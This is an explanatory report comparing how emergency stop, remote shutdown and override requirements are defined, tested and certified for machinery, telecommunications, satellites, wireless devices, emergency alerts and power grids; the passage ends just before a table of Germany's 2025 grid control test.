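The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a functional safety plan, intended to prevent systematic failures, that specifies who writes, checks and approves each document. In an example from a DGUV template, a colleague finds defects in a specification, its author revises it, and a third person releases it only after the colleague has passed the new version. The standard explicitly requires independent people only for validation, and they can work for the same company.

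### Testing the button, the circuit and the machine

The button has its own standard, IEC 60947-5-5, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) provides for type tests on samples as well as routine and sampling tests during production. Laboratories check the strength of the button or rope, operate the device repeatedly to test its mechanical durability, subject it to shock and vibration, and strike push-buttons with a hammer. The standard draws on general test methods for cold, dry heat, damp heat and salt mist.

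The new edition revises the test method for the latch, which must not hold the button down unless the device has sent the stop signal. It also adds rules for illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active. The colour change addresses the problem of portable controls with an inactive red button.

IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2016), the amended version of the first edition, had a separate clause on foot switches. The 2026 edition has no such clause, and it requires the maker to state whether the device is a push-button or a rope switch.

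EAO's *Emergency Stops What Designers Need to Know*, an article by a switch maker, gives the required mechanical life as more than 6,050 operations. The button in the worked example, pressed once every working day for 20 years, would complete 5,000 operations. If an operator tested it twice a day, it would pass 6,050 after about 12 years, so frequent testing can wear out a device that only just meets the standard. The much higher B10D value of 100,000 has a different purpose. An annex to the standard explains how to derive reliability data from durability tests by fitting a statistical curve to the failures.

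A good emergency stop button can still be wired incorrectly. Clause 18 of IEC 60204-1 covers verification of a machine's finished electrical equipment. It calls for checking the equipment against its documentation, measuring electrical protection such as the continuity of the earth connection, and testing that the functions work. A table in the standard lists verification among the subjects on which a maker and buyer may need to choose between measures or agree on additional or different ones, so two machines can both comply after different amounts of testing.

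Pressing the button once shows that the stop works when no part has failed. To check redundancy, a tester has to introduce a fault. Becker's slide presentation *EN ISO 13849-1 validation* includes fault injection among the steps for validating a circuit's category. A tester might disconnect one of the two wires from the button, or hold one contactor closed, and then press the button. In a Category 3 circuit, the machine must still stop. If the circuit is supposed to detect that fault, it must also prevent a restart.

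The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 took over these validation rules from ISO 13849-2. The edition of Part 2 that ISO (2013) describes combined analysis with testing and covered measurement accuracy and the number of samples. The draft replacement for Part 2 concentrates on design principles, proven components and fault exclusions. In that draft, ISO requires designers to justify and document each exclusion, but explains that words such as "robust" and "sufficient" have no numerical value there. The standards for particular machines have to supply the numbers, as they do for stopping times.

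ISO 13849-1 makes one part of the stopping time testable. According to DGUV, the designer must now specify a permitted response time for each safety function, measured from the demand to the safe state. A tester can stop the machine repeatedly at its highest speed and heaviest load and compare the results with that limit, although the maker still chooses the limit.

A single measurement before sale is also a poor guide to how an old machine stops. Hauke and colleagues note that wear can lengthen a guillotine's stopping time over its life of about 20 years, so its control system has to detect when the knife overruns its limit and stop the machine.

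### Rockets and statistical confidence

A flight safety system ends the flight of a rocket that strays off course, often by destroying it. For launches where a failure could do the most harm, the US Federal Aviation Administration's licensing rule, 14 CFR Part 450, requires the system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence.

A reliability of 0.999 allows one failure in 1,000 uses, and the 95 percent confidence level describes how strong the evidence for that reliability must be. If the true reliability were 0.999, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995. An operator relying on tests alone would therefore need 2,995 consecutive successes. Nobody can fly that many rockets as tests, so the rule requires a design reliability supported by suitable design, analysis and testing. Much of the evidence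 comes from tests of components.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a stop has no more than one dangerous failure per million hours, a machine builder would need about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure, or 342 machines running for a year. ISO 13849-1 instead lets the builder calculate the failure rate from component data. It doesn't require a confidence level for the final result, and some of the data are rough. For example, when a source doesn't separate dangerous failures from safe ones, Hauke and colleagues suggest assuming that half are dangerous.

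The two requirements also measure reliability differently, one per use and the other per hour of operation, but they can be compared by assuming a test interval. If the stop with one failure per million hours is tested yearly, it is available about 99.56 percent of the time, short of the 99.9 percent in the rocket rule. It would have to be tested every 2,000 hours, or about every 83 days, to reach that figure.

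### Self-declaration in Europe

Directive 2006/42/EC, the European law on machinery until January 2027, lets most makers declare conformity themselves. Makers of machines listed as more dangerous, such as certain presses and woodworking machines, may do so only if they fully follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The directive treats an emergency stop device sold separately as a safety component but leaves it off that list, which does include logic units that perform safety functions. Without a harmonised standard, makers of emergency stop buttons can therefore still declare conformity themselves, while makers of the safety relays behind them would need outside assessment.

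A maker that self-declares must still keep evidence in a technical file. Hauke and colleagues reproduce the directive's list of documents for this file, which includes circuit drawings, the risk assessment, calculations and test results. The maker may carry out the tests itself or choose a body to do so. It must show the file to national authorities when they give reasons for asking. Buyers receive the declaration and the instructions, so a factory owner generally can't recalculate the performance level or see which faults the designer excluded.

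IEC does not certify that products conform to its standards either, and it says it takes no responsibility for the work of the independent bodies that do. A statement that a button complies with IEC 60947-5-5 may therefore rest on a laboratory certificate or only on the maker's own tests.

### The new Machinery Regulation and self-learning parts

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Under it, a notified body will have to assess six categories of product even if the maker follows harmonised standards. Two of the six concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other covers machines with such systems built in, where the notified body assesses only those systems.

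A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when they come close could fall into these categories. A robot with a conventional emergency stop would not fall into them just because it uses machine learning to plan its movements. The wording is less clear about a camera system whose maker trains it once and sells it with its settings frozen. The maker could argue that the system no longer evolves, but an outside assessor would find it just as hard to predict what it might miss.

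Notified bodies will get little help from the main control system standard, ISO 13849-1:2023. DGUV reports that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The standard also excludes complex electronics from its class of well-tried components. An assessor can still use fault injection to test what happens when the camera loses power, but that doesn't show how often a working camera fails to recognise a person lying on the floor. Such a learned error is a systematic failure, so adding a second copy of the same software would not remove it.

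As adopted in 2024, before the Digital Omnibus amended it in 2026, the AI Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine and machinery law required outside assessment. The system then had to meet the Act's own requirements as well as those of machinery law, including human oversight under Article 14 of the Act.

The regulation also places the maker's duties on anyone who substantially modifies a machine after sale in a way that affects its safety. Those duties cover the modified part or, if the change affects the whole machine, all of it. The directive already had a similar effect in Germany, where, according to Hauke and colleagues, an essential change to an old machine brings it under the requirements for new ones. A factory that adds a faster drive may therefore have to check whether the emergency stop still works quickly enough.

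### Employers and laboratories in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the European declaration for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers and doesn't approve machines before sale. NFPA 79, the American electrical standard for industrial machinery, is close to IEC 60204-1 and uses the same stop categories. It binds a maker only if a contract or local code adopts it.

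Outside checks are more common for electrical safety. OSHA requires employers to use approved electrical equipment, and they usually show approval with a certificate from a nationally recognised testing laboratory. For custom-made equipment, OSHA can accept the maker's own test data if the employer keeps them for inspection. A laboratory's mark on a control panel may concern fire and electric shock, and doesn't necessarily mean anyone has checked the performance level of the machine's emergency stop.

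OSHA once required outside certification for one safety function. In 1988 it allowed mechanical presses to start automatically when a light curtain detected that the operator's hands had left the danger zone, provided an independent organisation recognised by OSHA validated each installation. When the agency reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on the role, so the requirement amounted to a ban on using the system.

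### Bypassed guards and stops that failed

A performance level applies only if people leave the safety equipment in place. In 2006 the HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, published a study of how often people defeat protective devices on machines. It estimated from a questionnaire survey that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37 percent of the devices on metalworking machines, and it linked about a quarter of accidents on those machines to bypassing. The figures are based on respondents' estimates and cover guards and interlocks more than emergency stops, so they can't serve as a failure rate for emergency stops.

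With a yearly test, the two-channel stop with 60 percent fault detection in the worked example would be unavailable about 0.1 percent of the time. Even if the true share of bypassed guards were only a tenth of the German estimate, it would be nearly 40 times that figure. Bypassed guards also make emergencies more likely, so people need the stop more often than its designer expected.

People usually bypass a guard because it slows down their work or blocks their view. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function, and DGUV advises them to consider practical use from the start. A tester can assess this motivation indirectly by watching people clear a jam or change a tool and seeing whether the guard gets in their way.

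Market surveillance findings are another reason to be cautious about self-declaration. In a joint project called NOMAD, authorities in several European countries examined the noise information in more than 1,500 sets of machine instructions from about 800 makers and found that about 80 percent of the sets did not meet the legal requirements. The project did not test emergency stops, and noise data are easier to neglect than a stop button. But the makers had declared that these machines met the directive, and an inspector could find the errors by reading the manual. Errors in a performance level calculation are harder to find because the inspector must first request the technical file.

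An emergency stop can fail after someone presses it. In August 2002, a hose burst while workers at DPC Enterprises in Festus, Missouri, were unloading chlorine from a railway tank car. They pressed the emergency shutdown buttons, but the valves that should have shut off the chlorine did not close fully. About 48,000 pounds escaped over roughly three hours, and 63 people from the surrounding area sought medical evaluation.

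The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the release, found that corrosion had built up inside the valves and that the company's maintenance programme had not detected it. A durability test of the buttons would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the valves. The company could have found it by pressing a button during a routine test and checking that every valve closed completely.

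## Remote stop and override in telecommunications

In a remote stop, a person commands equipment to stop over a communications link, usually because they are too far away to reach it. A radio engineer in a studio, for example, can shut down a hilltop transmitter. An override also comes from outside, but it takes precedence over the operator's control whether or not the equipment stops. During a national alert in the United States, a television station keeps transmitting but carries the government's message instead of its own programme. An automatic stop needs no command, as when some wireless routers leave a channel after detecting radar.

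A remote stop can fail in ways that a button wired to a machine can't. The command has to arrive, the receiver has to authenticate it by checking that the sender is authorized, and the equipment has to carry it out. If each step succeeded independently 99 percent of the time, the stop would work about 97 percent of the time. Stricter authentication makes it harder for a stranger to stop the equipment, but it may also lock out the real operator in an emergency.

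Transmitters have one advantage over hoists and humanoid robots, which is that their safe state is usually just silence.

### When the link is lost

A fail-safe timer stops the equipment when a stop command can't reach it, as on a radio-controlled crane. The control point sends a signal at regular intervals, each signal restarts a countdown, and the equipment stops if the countdown reaches zero.

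A short countdown causes more needless stops when the link is poor. Suppose the control point sends one signal a second and interference destroys 1 percent of them at random. A timer that trips after three missed signals in a row would stop the equipment needlessly about once every 12 days (0.01³ is one in a million, and a million seconds is 11.6 days). A timer that trips after five would do so about once every 300 years. Real interference comes in bursts, so the true rates would be higher. A timer also lets anyone who can jam the link stop the equipment.

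The Code of Federal Regulations' *Telecommand of an amateur station* limits remotely controlled amateur radio stations in the United States to three minutes of transmission if the control link malfunctions. A tester can check this by disconnecting the link and timing how long the station keeps transmitting. Testing is harder when the link still carries a signal but garbles the commands, because a badly designed timer might mistake the noise for a working link. The station must also display the telephone numbers of its licensee and at least one operator, so that a person who finds it transmitting out of control knows whom to call.

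### Three minutes to shut down a broadcaster

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates non-government radio use in the United States. Its *Transmission system operation* (2020) requires a broadcast station to go off the air within three minutes if it threatens life or property or is likely to disrupt other stations significantly. The limit is three hours for lesser faults, such as excessive power that causes no harmful interference. In both cases, the station may instead reduce its power until the excess radiation disappears.

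Staff must be able to turn the transmitter off at all times. If they work away from it, the control system must give them that ability continuously or include another way to take control and end the transmission within three minutes. A station with one telephone line to its transmitter and an engineer who lives half an hour away would not comply.

An inspector could disconnect the main link, ask the staff to shut down the transmitter, and time them. The rule is less exact about when the three minutes begin, which could be when the fault starts or when someone notices it. The licensee sets its own monitoring schedule, which must be good enough to show whether the station complies.

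### Silencing a satellite

The oldest rule on remotely stopping equipment in space is in the Radio Regulations, a treaty administered by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Article 22 (*Space services*) requires satellites to carry devices "to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the Regulations require it.

The American rule is looser than the treaty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* requires "definite cessation" but accepts battery life or a timer as well as a command from the ground, so a small satellite that transmits until its battery dies could comply with it but not with the treaty. The Code's *Space station*, which covers amateur satellites, is closer to the treaty and requires them to stop transmitting by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it.

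In July 2026 the FCC adopted satellite rules to replace its old ones. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) keeps the list of acceptable devices and extends the duty to earth stations, the ground equipment that communicates with satellites. It also requires licensees to secure satellite commands against unauthorised use. The rules set no time limit or test for either duty.

"Immediate" is hard to interpret for a satellite. A radio command takes about an eighth of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays 36,000 kilometres above the same point on the equator. A satellite at 500 kilometres circles the Earth roughly every 95 minutes, and a single ground station can contact it for perhaps ten minutes on each favourable pass. An operator with one station may therefore have to wait hours to send the command. A tester who counts that wait could fail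 a satellite that might pass if timing started when the command arrived.

The device also has to keep working during the fault that makes it necessary. If one computer runs both the transmitter and the command receiver, a crash could leave the transmitter on and the satellite unable to act on a command to turn it off. Guidance from the International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) therefore recommends a control system that works independently of all other systems.

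The ITU doesn't inspect satellites before launch. It depends on national governments to enforce the rule, and some designers seem to have ignored it. *Cessation of emissions* (Timofeev, 2003), a letter to governments from the then director of the ITU's radio bureau, warned that satellites using crowded frequency bands might not consistently include the required device. It reminded governments of the obligation but announced no test or penalty.

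A satellite can have a remote stop device and still keep transmitting. In April 2010 Galaxy 15, a communications satellite operated by Intelsat, stopped responding to commands while its transmitters stayed on. It drifted past other geostationary satellites, whose operators had to adjust their operations to avoid interference. In December, more than eight months after the failure, it lost its orientation and its battery ran down, which ended the transmissions. Its electronics then reset, and it accepted commands again.

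### Wireless equipment that gives way to radar

Many Wi-Fi routers and outdoor internet links share 5 GHz channels with weather and military radars. To use these channels in the United States, the routers and links need dynamic frequency selection, which detects radar pulses, automatically stops transmission on the affected channel and moves the equipment to another.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices* gives numbers for almost every part of the function:

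- Before using a channel, the equipment must listen for radar for 60 seconds.
- It must respond to signals as weak as −64 decibel-milliwatts, or about 0.4 billionths of a watt. Some low-power devices have a slightly easier threshold.
- After detecting a radar, it must end all transmissions on the channel within 10 seconds. Normal traffic may continue for only 200 milliseconds of that time, and short control signals may use part of the rest.
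- It must then stay off the channel for at least 30 minutes.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's use of radio, had studied the limits with the Defense Department and industry. In comments to the FCC, NTIA (2003) called the detection threshold, the move time and the 30-minute absence fundamental to protecting government radars and opposed any relaxation.

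The rule had exact numbers but was not testable straight away, because the FCC's *Revision of Parts 2 and 15 of the Commission’s Rules to Permit* (2003) came with only interim test procedures. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019), an NTIA history of the technology, describes three more years of work on adequate procedures. NTIA built a test system at its laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, and then transferred it to the FCC.

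#### The laboratory test

A laboratory connects an access point to a second device, sends data between them, and injects simulated radar pulses from a signal generator. An analyser records when each transmission ends, which gives the move time. Technicians then watch the abandoned channel for half an hour to see whether the equipment returns too early.

Testing detection takes longer because the equipment may catch one burst of pulses and miss the next. The FCC's procedure uses several radar types that vary in pulse width and spacing. For each of four short-pulse types, the laboratory runs at least 30 trials, and the equipment must detect the radar in at least 60 percent of them. The average detection rate across the four types must be at least 80 percent, as must the rate for a separate long-pulse type. ITU (2009) explains that accurate results require many repetitions, which can raise the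 cost of the equipment. Japan reduced the test burden by grouping similar radars and testing random samples from each group.

Equipment that only just meets the 80 percent pass mark will probably still detect a rotating radar within a few sweeps. If it has an 80 percent chance of detecting each sweep, and misses are independent, it will miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times. Misses are not always independent, however, because an access point behind a concrete wall may miss every sweep.

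The laboratory and the certifier can be separate organisations. In one typical case, the testing company DEKRA examined an Aerohive access point at its laboratory in Suzhou, China, and reported that it passed. The report lists the FCC procedure DEKRA followed and the laboratory's FCC designation number. A telecommunication certification body, a private organisation recognised by the FCC, reviews such reports and issues the certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits selling or operating equipment without the required authorisation.

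Anyone can look up a certified device by its FCC identifier and usually read its test report. Buyers of European machinery have no such access to the maker's technical file.

#### Certified equipment that still interfered

In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference at several of its Terminal Doppler Weather Radars, which warn airports of sudden wind changes. Field engineers traced the interference to 5 GHz devices from more than one manufacturer. The devices had dynamic frequency selection, a function meant to detect radar signals and move the device to another channel. Other devices later interfered with the radars that track rockets at launch ranges on both coasts.

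Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the cases to two problems. Some operators had modified certified equipment, for example by selecting the wrong country in its settings or fitting an uncertified antenna, so that it no longer responded to radar. Other equipment failed to detect the radar. The laboratory test covers a sample in its approved configuration, so it could not have caught the modifications.

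The test also depends on assumptions about the network. An access point usually monitors for radar on behalf of the devices connected to it. If it sits in a valley and one of those devices is on a roof in view of the radar, the access point may not detect the radar while the device interferes with it. Sanders and colleagues also question the assumption that software updates after certification will leave radar detection intact.

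The FCC has fined or proposed to fine several operators. In 2013 it proposed a $202,000 penalty for Towerstream, an internet provider, over interference with airport weather radars. In 2019 it proposed penalties of $25,000 each for three providers in Puerto Rico over interference with the radar serving San Juan, where engineers had investigated the same problem a decade earlier. These cases show that certification did not end the interference. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, because they include only transmitters that investigators found.

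In 2014 the FCC changed its technical rules and test procedures to protect the radars better. Manufacturers must now prevent others from reprogramming a device to work outside its certified settings, and prevent its operator from disabling radar detection. They explain how they do this when they apply for certification. A laboratory can try to defeat a software lock, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence of compliance than a timing measurement, because someone may later find another way in.

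#### Permission that expires

Some 6 GHz access points, by contrast, may transmit only while they have current permission. They must contact an approved frequency coordination system at least once a day for a list of available channels. If an access point fails to make contact one day, it may continue transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the next day and must then stop until it reaches the system.

The FCC can order a coordination system to end transmissions in a particular area. An access point that last contacted the system just after midnight on Monday, and then lost its connection, could keep transmitting until late on Wednesday. The FCC's rule allows this delay of almost three days, but an access point that obeys the rule will stop even if it never receives a command.

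### The Emergency Alert System

The Emergency Alert System lets the US President address the public through radio and television. Broadcasters, cable systems and satellite services must interrupt their programmes to carry a national emergency message. This is an override rather than a stop, because the stations stay on the air.

A national message can travel by two routes. In the older one, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sends it to a few dozen specially protected stations, and other stations monitor those and pass the alert on to more stations. The newer route is an internet feed. On both routes, the receiving equipment reads the type of alert and the area it covers from a digital code at the start of the message. Manufacturers must have this equipment certified under the FCC's approval system, as they do for 5 GHz routers.

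Stations run weekly and monthly tests, and FEMA conducts national ones. On the day of a national test, each participant tells the FCC through an online form whether it received the alert and passed it on. It must file a more detailed report within 45 days. The FCC publishes the combined results, which are self-reported and exclude participants that don't file.

| National tests | Route | Reporting participants that received the alert |
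|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Station to station | About 82 percent |
| 2016 to 2018 | Internet feed, with station relay | 95 to 96 percent |
| 2019 | Station to station | About 82 percent |
| 2021 | Station to station | About 89 percent |

The internet accounts for much of the difference between the years, so the higher rates don't show that the older route improved. When FEMA left the internet out in 2019, reception fell back to its 2011 level. The October 2023 test used the internet feed again, so its result would poorly predict reception in an emergency without the internet.

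The reports also list separate figures for receiving the alert and relaying it. In 2016, about 95 percent of participants received the alert but only about 85 percent relayed it, so roughly one in ten recipients did not pass it on. In 2021, the figures were 89 and 87 percent, and most of the failures were by then due to stations not receiving the alert.

National tests measure whether stations receive an alert, but not how easily someone could trigger a false one. In February 2013 intruders broke into the alert equipment of several television stations and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Some stations had never changed the factory passwords. In October 2014 a syndicated radio show played a recording of the 2011 national test, and some equipment accepted the old code as genuine and relayed it to other stations and cable subscribers. The show's owner, iHeartMedia,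 paid a $1 million penalty.

### Shutdown powers without a public test

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the President much broader powers. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the President may close radio stations or have their equipment removed. A separate provision on wire communications applies only in a war or threat of war. The government must pay the owners fair compensation.

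The section doesn't specify how a station would receive and authenticate a shutdown order or how quickly it must comply. Congress wrote the section decades before the internet, and lawyers disagree about which modern networks it covers. An outsider can check whether the President has issued a proclamation but has no standard for judging whether a shutdown would work.

The government used this power in CONELRAD, a Cold War programme that ran from 1951 to 1963. During an attack warning, most stations had to go off the air so that enemy bombers couldn't navigate by their signals, and the rest had to move to 640 or 1240 kilohertz. The government could test compliance in drills, because anyone with a radio could hear whether a local station had gone silent or changed frequency.

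Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) covers the shutdown and restoration of mobile phone networks during a national crisis. After the London bombings of July 2005, the authorities cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels, and the US government adopted SOP 303 in 2006. State homeland security officials or the Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown. A federal coordination centre asks them questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and then notifies the phone companies.

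Most details of SOP 303, the federal shutdown procedure, are secret. In August 2011 the San Francisco area's BART rail system cut mobile service in several stations to disrupt a protest. BART used its own underground equipment rather than SOP 303, but the incident led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, to request the federal procedure from the Department of Homeland Security, which refused to release most of it. A trial court ruled for the group in 2013, but an appeals court largely sided with the government in 2015.

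The government argued that criminals could use the document to impersonate officials and shut down or restore a network. That is a reasonable argument for withholding passwords and telephone numbers, but not every test result. The FCC publishes success rates for the Emergency Alert System without revealing how to send a national alert. Similar figures for SOP 303 could show how long a simulated request took to reach each company and whether the company rejected forged requests.

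Testing a real shutdown would be more dangerous than testing the alert system. Shutting down a mobile network also cuts off emergency calls, so a shutdown isn't a safe state for everyone who depends on the network. Officials could test the messages and authentication without turning off the network, but that wouldn't verify the shutdown itself. A California law passed in 2013 instead addresses who may order a shutdown. It generally requires a court order before a government agency can interrupt communications service to protect public safety.

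### California's smartphone law

SB 962, a California law signed in August 2014, requires smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to have a remote lock that their owners can use if the phone is stolen. The lock must make the phone's main features, including calls, messages and apps, unusable to a thief, with an exemption for emergency calls. It must survive a factory reset and be reversible by the owner, and the phone must offer to enable it during the initial set-up.

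These criteria describe what the phone must do and let the maker choose the technology. A tester could lock a phone from another device, reset it and try to use it, which would give a clear result for most of the criteria. However, the criteria set no time limit, and the duty applies only once the command has been "successfully communicated to the smartphone". A thief can therefore delay the lock indefinitely by switching the phone off or wrapping it in metal foil, and the maker would not be in breach.

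The law lets prosecutors seek penalties of $500 to $2,500 for each phone that a seller knowingly sells without the feature. It doesn't appoint a certifier or require a laboratory test, so it relies more on complaints and investigations after sale than the FCC's approval of wireless equipment does.

Supporters of such laws pointed to the fall in thefts of Apple products after the company introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. According to a June 2014 report by New York's attorney general, robberies involving Apple products in New York City fell by 19 percent in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier, while those involving Samsung products rose by more than 40 percent. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell by 38 percent in the six months after the lock was introduced, and Samsung robberies rose by 12 percent.

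The comparison between brands is stronger evidence than a citywide decline, which might reflect better policing or a general fall in crime. It suggests that the lock deterred thieves from taking iPhones. But some of them may have switched to Samsung phones, in which case total thefts would have fallen by less than iPhone thefts did. Changes in each brand's sales could also have affected the numbers.

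None of these figures can measure the effect of SB 962, because they predate July 2015. Consumer Reports' estimate that phone thefts in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014 is also too early. By the time the law took effect, the main manufacturers and phone companies had promised similar features nationwide, so there was no obvious group of states without them to use as a comparison. Theft totals also don't show how many owners sent a lock command, how many phones received it, or how many thieves got around it.

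## Disconnecting many devices at once: power grid rules

A power grid operator sometimes has to stop thousands of devices at once, but it doesn't need every one of them to respond. If 90 percent of a region's solar panels switch off on command, that may be enough, whereas a press whose stop works 90 percent of the time is dangerous. Compliance for a fleet of devices is therefore a percentage, and a requirement has to specify what the percentage measures.

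### Why operators cut generation or demand

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value of 50 hertz in Europe and Australia or 60 hertz in North America. Too much generation raises the frequency. Power stations disconnect to protect their turbines when the frequency strays too far from normal, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

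Engineers estimate how fast the frequency initially changes with this formula:

Change in hertz per second = normal frequency × power imbalance ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

If a 50-hertz grid has 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines and suddenly loses 1.5 gigawatts of generation, its frequency falls by 50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 120), or 0.31 hertz per second. Without any response, the frequency would drop by 1 hertz in just over three seconds, which is too little time for an operator to make a phone call.

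Other emergencies leave minutes or hours to respond. An overloaded power line takes time to heat up, and forecasters can often predict a surplus of solar power. *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025), a report by Australia's grid operator, AEMO, is about such surpluses. On a mild, sunny day, rooftop panels can meet so much of the demand that the remainder is less than the minimum output of the large generators that keep the grid stable. The operator then has to cut rooftop generation.

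In load shedding, the opposite measure, the operator disconnects customers because the available generation can't supply everyone. Engineers call it firm load shedding when it affects customers who haven't agreed to interruptions.

### Automatic load shedding in North America

In underfrequency load shedding, relays in substations measure the grid's frequency and open circuit breakers when it falls below a set threshold, cutting off whole neighbourhoods. Because no person starts this process, it resembles a machine's protective stop more than an emergency stop.

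The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids, and they become binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. NERC's standard PRC-006 requires the load shedding programme as a whole to cope, in simulations, with a generation shortfall of up to 25 percent of demand, such as 30 gigawatts of generation for 40 gigawatts of load. The simulated frequency must stay above a specified curve for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. Planners must repeat the assessment at least every five years.

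Engineers can check the requirement with a grid model, and two engineers using the same model should reach the same result. Testing it on a real grid would cause a blackout, so utilities test the relays instead, at least every 6 years, or every 12 if the relay monitors itself. The maintenance standard, PRC-005, doesn't require periodic maintenance of the coils that trip ordinary distribution breakers in these schemes. A few stuck breakers barely change the total load disconnected across a grid, whereas a similar gap in maintenance on a machine could leave its only emergency stop broken.

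In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas disabled many power stations and their gas supplies. Automatic relays were set to cut 5 percent of the load at 59.3 hertz and a further 10 percent at each of two lower thresholds. The frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the first threshold, while control room staff ordered utilities to disconnect customers manually. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes at that level power stations would have started to disconnect automatically.

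The manual cuts, which peaked at about 20,000 megawatts, saved the grid. But utilities couldn't rotate them among customers as planned, and many homes had no power for days in freezing weather, which endangered the people living there.

On lines with rooftop solar, a relay can work correctly and still make a power shortage worse. If the homes on a distribution line use 5 megawatts while their panels produce 8, disconnecting the line removes 3 megawatts of supply from a grid already short of power.

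### Five seconds from the input port

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016) sets technical conditions for connecting new generators to the grid. Article 13(6) requires a generator to have an input port and to stop active power output within five seconds of receiving an instruction at that port. The requirement applies from 800 watts, so it covers an ordinary rooftop solar system. The largest generators must instead adjust their output to a target set by the grid operator.

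A laboratory can send a signal to the port and time how long the output takes to reach zero, and two laboratories should agree on the result. However, the five seconds start only when the instruction arrives. The article gives the grid operator the right to specify equipment for remote operation but doesn't require it to do so, so a generator can comply with nothing connected to its port.

The regulation makes the owner responsible for compliance. An accredited certifier can issue a certificate for a type of equipment, and the owner can use it as evidence. For the smallest generators, the owner or installer mostly just sends the grid operator a form describing the installation. Larger generators need more documents and tests, and the operator may attend the tests.

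The European Commission specifies in Article 42 that tests of individual generating units should aim to demonstrate compliance. The operator may accept alternative tests if they are efficient and sufficient to demonstrate compliance, so two operators could ask for different evidence about identical units. The operator must also assess compliance throughout the plant's life and can request new tests after a failure or modification. These provisions don't set a minimum share of a region's generators that must respond to a command.

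In July 2026, the European Commission drafted the *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), which would repeal and replace the 2016 regulation.

### What "cease to energize" means in America

IEEE 1547 is the American standard for connecting solar panels, batteries and other small power sources to local grids. It isn't binding by itself, but many states and utilities require it. In the 2018 edition, "cease to energize" means to stop delivering active power, which does useful work, and to limit the exchange of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any.

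A device can cease to energize the grid without opening a switch or disconnecting, and a battery may continue charging. A line worker therefore can't treat an inverter that has ceased to energize as isolated, just as a mechanic can't rely on an emergency stop during repairs.

The standard requires a device to cease to energize and trip within two seconds if the operator withdraws its permission to run or if part of the grid becomes an electrical island, meaning that local generators are still supplying it after it has lost its connection to the main grid. Once voltage and frequency have returned to normal, a tripped device usually waits five minutes before reconnecting.

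UL 1741 is the product safety standard that laboratories use to certify inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current to the grid's alternating current. Its Supplement SB applies the test procedures of IEEE 1547.1. For the islanding test, technicians connect a sample inverter to a simulated grid and to a load that absorbs almost exactly the power the inverter produces. They then disconnect the simulated grid and time how long the inverter keeps supplying the load. The test is hard because, with the load so closely matched, voltage and frequency barely change when technicians disconnect the grid.

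A nationally recognised testing laboratory certifies the design based on these type tests. At the customer's property, an electrical inspector usually looks for the laboratory's mark, and the utility may require or witness a commissioning test. IEEE 1547 requires the device to have an interface for receiving commands but does not cover the communication network, so, as in Europe, a certified device may have no working connection to anyone who could command it to stop.

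### How certified devices can miss a fleet target

Suppose 200,000 rooftop systems are each generating 4 kilowatts, or 800 megawatts in total, and the operator needs to cut 700 megawatts. Every inverter has a valid certificate. The operator can reach 80 percent of them, and 95 percent of those it reaches work correctly:

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

So 76 percent respond, which cuts 608 megawatts, 92 short of the 700 the operator needs. At that rate, the operator would need to control about 921 megawatts of solar generation to cut 700. Perfect inverters would raise the response only to 80 percent, so better communications would help more than stricter type tests.

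If each system failed independently, the response of such a large fleet would nearly always fall within 0.2 percentage points of 76 percent. But systems share internet providers, software and manufacturers' servers. If a server that relays commands to a quarter of the fleet breaks down, the response falls to 57 percent, or 456 megawatts. An average from past tests can therefore overstate the response an operator can count on in an emergency.

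### Germany's yearly test

A German law passed in early 2025 requires grid operators to demonstrate every year that the plants connected to their networks respond to control signals. The law followed increasingly frequent periods when electricity could not be sold at normal prices, according to the parliamentary committee's report on the bill, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie* (2025).

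*Strom im Überfluss* (2026), a briefing by TransnetBW, one of Germany's four transmission grid operators, reports the results of the first nationwide test, held in 2025. The test covered only plants of 100 kilowatts or more. The table shows the percentage that operators could control.

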